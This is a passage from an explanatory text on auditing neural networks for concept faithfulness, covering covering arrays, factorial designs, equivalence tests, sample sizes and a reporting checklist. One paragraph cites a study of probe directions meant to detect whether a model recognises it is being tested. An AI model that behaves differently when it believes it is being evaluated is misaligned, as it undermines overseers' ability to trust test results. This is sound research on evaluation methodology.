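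Among questions that each model answered correctly with no changes and with each change alone, Qwen2.5-VL failed 28.7 percent under at least one combination of changes, and Qwen3-VL failed 25.8 percent. Only about 0.5 percent of individual answers were wrong, because a typical affected question failed under about seven of its 400 combinations. About 90 percent of the failures recurred when rerun, so most were not random noise.

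The next table gives the share of affected questions that 25 tests per question would have found.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke three other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random testing but did worse than the simple rule of trying the strongest changes first. One reason is that the arrays covered only pairs of the four factors that described the kind and strength of each change, while the failures often depended on a particular setting of all four. Covering all four together would have required testing all 400 combinations. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs of factors and discovering failures are "distinct objectives".

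Testing only the strongest changes also misses failures. Of the Qwen questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum strengths, 11 to 14 percent failed under another combination. Results from other models helped most, but collecting them from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of model calls, so this method is practical mainly for a team that has already tested similar models. The study is only indirect evidence about concept audits because it measured whether answers were correct, not whether internal representations were sound.

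Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, also used covering arrays to find errors in rare kinds of image. They used the arrays to choose descriptions for an image generator, then tested classifiers on the generated images. They found unusual scenes in which one classifier often mistook minivans for snowplows and another mistook them for police vans. They ranked each combination by the classifier's median score so that a few badly generated images would not decide the result.

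Evolutionary search instead keeps the tests that come closest to failure, mixes their settings and changes some at random. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied it to features of prompts, such as tone, topic and misspellings, in tests of chatbots and in-car assistants. It found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, which included random and combinatorial testing. The researchers removed near-identical prompts, but the search may not have found 2.5 times as many kinds of failure, because searches tend to return to weaknesses they have already found.

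Search and coverage work well together because they fail in different ways. Search is guided by near misses, and there are none when a failure leaves the score unchanged until the last factor is in place. A covering array doesn't need near misses, but it guarantees coverage only of combinations up to a chosen number of factors, called its strength. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses a covering array for settings with a few distinct values and a targeted search for continuous ones.

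### Covering a combination without seeing the failure

A run may include the faulty combination without the fault showing in the response. In the invented mug model, the score drops by 4 whenever a blurred overhead picture includes a person. The Plackett-Burman run with this combination also includes a mug, and the score falls from 2.5 to −1.5. If a score above zero means "mug", the model gives a wrong answer and the auditor sees the fault.

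Reversing the mug column gives an equally good covering array, but the only picture with the faulty combination now has no mug, and its score falls from −3.5 to −7.5. An auditor who records only the answer misses the fault, because the model still correctly answers "no mug". A wrong answer requires a combination of four factors instead of three, because a mug must also be present. Covering every combination of any four of the six factors takes 21 runs, compared with 12 for any three.

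The auditor should therefore record the score itself and, when choosing the strength, count any condition needed to make the failure visible. The auditor should keep the result for each prompt, because averaging can also hide a combination that breaks only a few prompts.

The auditor also has to know what the right response is. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the oracle problem, and note that a thousand test inputs are of little use without the correct outputs. The problem is easier in concept audits, because an auditor may not know what score a mug should get but does know that turning the camera should not change it much.

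### What a partial audit cannot rule out

Without assumptions about the model, an auditor can rule out a failure at one unknown configuration of k two-level factors only by testing all 2^k configurations. If the auditor tests all but one and every test passes, the results would be the same whether the model passes or fails at the untested configuration.

Choosing runs adaptively does not help, because earlier results do not show where the failure is. Random runs without repeats would have to cover 996,148 configurations, or 95 percent of them, for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Sparse recovery does not work either, because the failure spreads evenly over all 1,048,576 coefficients.

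Any guarantee with fewer runs has to rest on an assumption. If no failure needs more than t factors and the response always reveals it, a covering array of strength t is enough to find every failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that strengths of four to six found all the known faults in several studies of ordinary software, but that this does not guarantee finding every defect. The array cannot test the assumption about t, though a few runs outside the array might refute that assumption.

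Knowledge of the model's structure can reduce the number of runs much further. Suppose twenty factors fall into four groups of five, and a failure can depend only on factors within one group. Then 32 runs cover every possible failure, because each run can test one combination from every group. The grouping is hard to justify, though, since most layers of a network can mix information from all of its inputs.

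Evidence from inside the network can also turn a rare failure into an ordinary main effect. Suppose a hidden unit causes the five-factor failure. It adds 1 for each factor at +1, subtracts 4, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 only when all five factors are at +1, so each factor's coefficient is 1/32. But before the cut-off at zero, the total is

−1.5 + 0.5 · (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5)

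and each factor's coefficient is 1/2, sixteen times as large. An auditor who measured this total could identify all five factors from a few runs, even if none of those runs triggered the failure, and then test the suspect combination directly.

The auditor would first have to find the right unit among thousands, many of which respond to several factors without doing any harm. In a real network, the failure may also involve many units. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) proposes one way to search internally, which is to choose inputs that produce new combinations of neuron activity. For example, four neurons that can each be on or off form six pairs, with four possible combinations per pair. Tests that produce all four combinations for four of the pairs and two combinations for each of the other two cover 20 of the 24, or 83.3 percent. However, Wan and Wang cite later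 work in which covering more neuron activity did not reliably find more defects. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for suggesting configurations to run, since each suggestion takes only a few runs to check.

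## How many prompts to run and how to report the result

Besides choosing the configurations, the auditor has to choose the prompts or images to run them on. Even when the network is deterministic, the measured effects vary somewhat with the choice of prompts. Using more prompts reduces this noise. If the model's answers are partly random, as a chatbot's usually are, the auditor also needs to run each prompt several times.

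### New prompts or the same ones

Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores across prompts within a configuration. If the auditor draws new prompts for every configuration, all N runs are independent. In a balanced two-level design, the variance of 4σ²/N from the first section then gives every effect the standard error

SE = 2σ/√N

Precision depends on the total number of runs, not on the number of configurations. With 864 runs, 54 prompts in each of 16 configurations give the same precision as 27 in each of 32, but the 32-configuration design can have less aliasing. It is therefore usually the better choice, unless the auditor needs an accurate score for each configuration.

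If the auditor uses the same prompts in every configuration, consistent differences in score between prompts cancel out. When scores on the same prompt have correlation r between any two configurations, the standard error falls to 2σ·√(1 − r)/√N. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so a quarter of the runs are enough for the same precision. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, estimated that comparing a compressed model with its original required 2.3 to 14.7 times fewer questions, depending on the benchmark, when both were tested on the same questions instead of separate samples.

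The formula with r fails if a factor has different effects on different prompts. It is safer to calculate the factor's effect separately for each of the m prompts, find the standard deviation s of those effects, and use s/√m as the standard error. With 16 configurations and the same total number of runs, reusing prompts is more precise than drawing new ones only if s is less than σ/2.

### Which prompts the result describes

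The standard error s/√m applies when the auditor wants to generalize to a wider population of similar prompts. If the network is deterministic and the auditor cares only about the m prompts tested, such as a company's fixed set of forms, there is no sampling error, although aliasing remains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on all questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the benchmark's questions but not in their accuracy on the wider set.

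Psychologists use the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of drawing conclusions about language in general from a few particular words. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the idea to Herbert Clark, who criticised researchers for this mistake in 1973.

Prompts written from one template provide less evidence than their number suggests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions meant to reveal whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 pairs of wordings, each contrasting a test with ordinary use. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between the direction's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Noël estimates that unlimited extra test items would raise the reliability of a comparison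 between models from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from only four models and changed in two other model families, but wording mattered more than items in all three families.

A factor's effect can also vary between templates. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate from one template has a standard error of at least 0.2, however many prompts the audit uses. With nine templates, the minimum falls to 0.07.

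### Showing that an effect is negligible

Most of an audit's claims are about effects that should be absent, and a non-significant result does not show that they are. Suppose σ is 1 and an audit with 64 independent runs estimates the effect of the background as 0.15. The standard error is 0.25, so the 95 percent interval runs from −0.34 to 0.64. The effect is not significant, but it could be as large as 0.6. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

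In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The auditor first declares a margin, the largest effect that would not matter, and then tests whether the data rule out effects at or above the margin and, in a second test, effects at or below minus the margin. If each test uses a 5 percent significance level, both succeed when the 90 percent confidence interval, the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin. The table gives four possible results for a margin of 0.2.

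| Runs | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | −0.34 to 0.64 | −0.26 to 0.56 | Undecided |
| 864 | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Real but negligible |
| 864 | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.46 | Too large |

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports results like those in the third row. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence had a detectable difference in accuracy between the languages, but the difference was at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the 10-point margin.

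The number of independent runs needed is

N = 4σ² · (z_α + z_β/2)² / margin²

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5 percent level and z_β/2 is 1.282 for 80 percent power, which is the chance of passing if the true effect is zero. With σ = 1 and a margin of 0.2, this gives 4 × 8.56/0.04, or about 857 runs. In a 16-configuration design, the auditor would round up to 54 prompts per configuration, or 864 runs. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

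The calculation gives too few runs if the true effect is small but not zero. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, explains that z_β, here 0.842, then replaces z_β/2, and the distance from the true effect to the margin replaces the margin. For a true effect of 0.1, the audit needs about 2,470 runs. Singh's tables of required questions assume a true difference of zero but use 0.842, which gives a power of 60 percent instead of the stated 80. The counts should be about 1.39 times as large, so the 2,164 questions listed for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, should be about 3,000.

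### Choosing the margin

The margin should follow from the tolerance set at the start of the audit. If auditors expect the concept's own effect to be 2σ, a tolerance of one tenth gives a margin of 0.2σ. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) also used a margin of about 0.2 standard deviations, which was 3 points on a 100-point scale. Many researchers declare no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

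*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin at which its data would pass. For the second row of the table, that margin is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.068 = 0.14. The auditor can report it alongside the declared margin for readers with stricter requirements.

An interaction is defined as half the difference between two effects, so a margin of 0.2 lets colour's effect differ by 0.4 between the kitchen and the street. Limiting the full difference to 0.2 requires a margin of 0.1, and therefore four times as many runs. Walwyn and colleagues explain that the statistician Frank Yates introduced the half partly to give main effects and interactions the same precision.

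Running more prompts does not help if the intervention could hardly have changed the response. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) patched a few attention heads at the last position before the answer and found no effect on a model's predictions. But interventions at that position could affect less than 2 percent of the total prediction error, so the experiment could not have detected an effect. An audit should therefore include at least one change known to affect the response.

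### Testing many effects

A 16-configuration design gives estimates of 15 effects. Even if none were real, independent tests at a 5 percent threshold would flag at least one 54 percent of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests.

This correction makes real effects harder to detect. For example, *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 96 California lawyers each received one email from an invented client accused of drunk driving. Each email signalled one of eight combinations of the client's race, gender and income, and each combination went to 12 lawyers. Lawyers replied 18.75 percentage points more often when the name suggested a white client. The standard error was 9.17 points and the p-value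 was 0.041, but correcting for seven effects raised the p-value to 0.29.

The experiment was also so small that it would detect a true race effect equal to the estimate only 53 percent of the time. Pashley and colleagues calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting the race effect together with two effects of about 10 points would require 768 lawyers, or 1,152 with the Bonferroni correction. They prefer uncorrected tests for screening. An auditor can follow this advice if they then use new prompts to retest any effects found in screening, which also removes the selection bias described earlier.

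For a yes-or-no response, the standard error is still 2σ/√N, with σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. If p differs between configurations, the auditor averages σ² over them. Since σ cannot exceed 0.5, 857 independent runs are always enough for a margin of 10 percentage points. A margin of 5 points takes up to 3,426 runs, and a margin of 2 points takes up to about 21,400.

Equivalence tests need a multiple-testing correction only for some claims. If the auditor claims that all 14 effects other than the concept's are negligible, every test has to pass, so the chance of wrongly approving the model is at most 5 percent without any correction. But a sound model often fails. If the tests are independent and each has 80 percent power, all 14 pass only 4 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent takes about 1,650 runs, or 103 prompts per configuration. If the auditor instead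 certifies only the effects that pass, a correction is necessary. *NOLLI* used Holm's method, a less strict version of Bonferroni's, for its 12 models.

### Effects that cancel across prompts

A factor's average effect can be negligible even when the factor changes the score substantially on every prompt. Suppose an auditor runs the same 54 prompts in all configurations, and changing the background raises the score by 0.8 on half of them and lowers it by 0.8 on the other half. The mean effect is zero and its standard error is about 0.11, so the 90 percent interval is −0.18 to 0.18, and the background passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

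Singh found this kind of cancellation in public records of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the two models got different questions right.

The auditor can see such changes only by reusing prompts. In the experiment with lawyers, each lawyer received one email, so no analysis could establish how much the effect varied between lawyers. A network can process the same prompt in every configuration, so the auditor should report the spread of the effects across prompts and the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds the margin. If the effect exceeds the margin on none of 54 randomly drawn prompts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would do so on fewer than 5.4 percent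 of similar prompts. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 prompts, again with no effect above the margin. If the large effects occur mainly in one kind of prompt, the next audit should include the kind of prompt as a factor.

### A reporting checklist

Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting such experiments. In *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) ask for the factors and levels, the main comparisons, any interaction assumed in the sample size, and all exclusions with reasons. Singh also asks for the result on every test item, so that others can repeat the analysis. The checklist below includes these requirements and adds those specific to networks. Its examples come from the 16-configuration mug audit with E = ABC and F = BCD, here run on the same 54 scenes in every configuration.

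| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and response | Only the mug affects the raw mug score |
| Factors and levels, with checks that each intervention worked | Six factors; people checked a sample of pictures from every configuration |
| Configurations run and excluded | 16 of 64, none excluded; four follow-up configurations listed separately |
| Alias table | A with DEF, AC with BE, AD with EF, and so on |
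| Highest order of interaction assumed to matter | Two factors |
| Prompts and the population they represent | 54 scenes from nine room layouts, reused in every configuration |
| Margins, power and corrections, fixed in advance | 0.4 points, a tenth of the mug's expected effect; 80% power for each effect |
| Results | Every effect with its 90% interval and spread across scenes, the worst configuration, and all individual scores |
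| Confirmation data | New scenes, and configurations outside the original 16 |
| Failures the audit could not detect | Any fault that needs a person, an overhead camera and blur, but no mug |

The auditor can work out much of the last item before running anything. A short program can list every combination of levels that the chosen configurations omit. The 16 mug configurations omit 24 of the 240 combinations of four levels, including the one in the table. The alias table shows which effects could cancel, such as AC and BE if they have opposite signs. For each of these gaps, the report should describe the follow-up run that closed it or explain why the auditor left it open.
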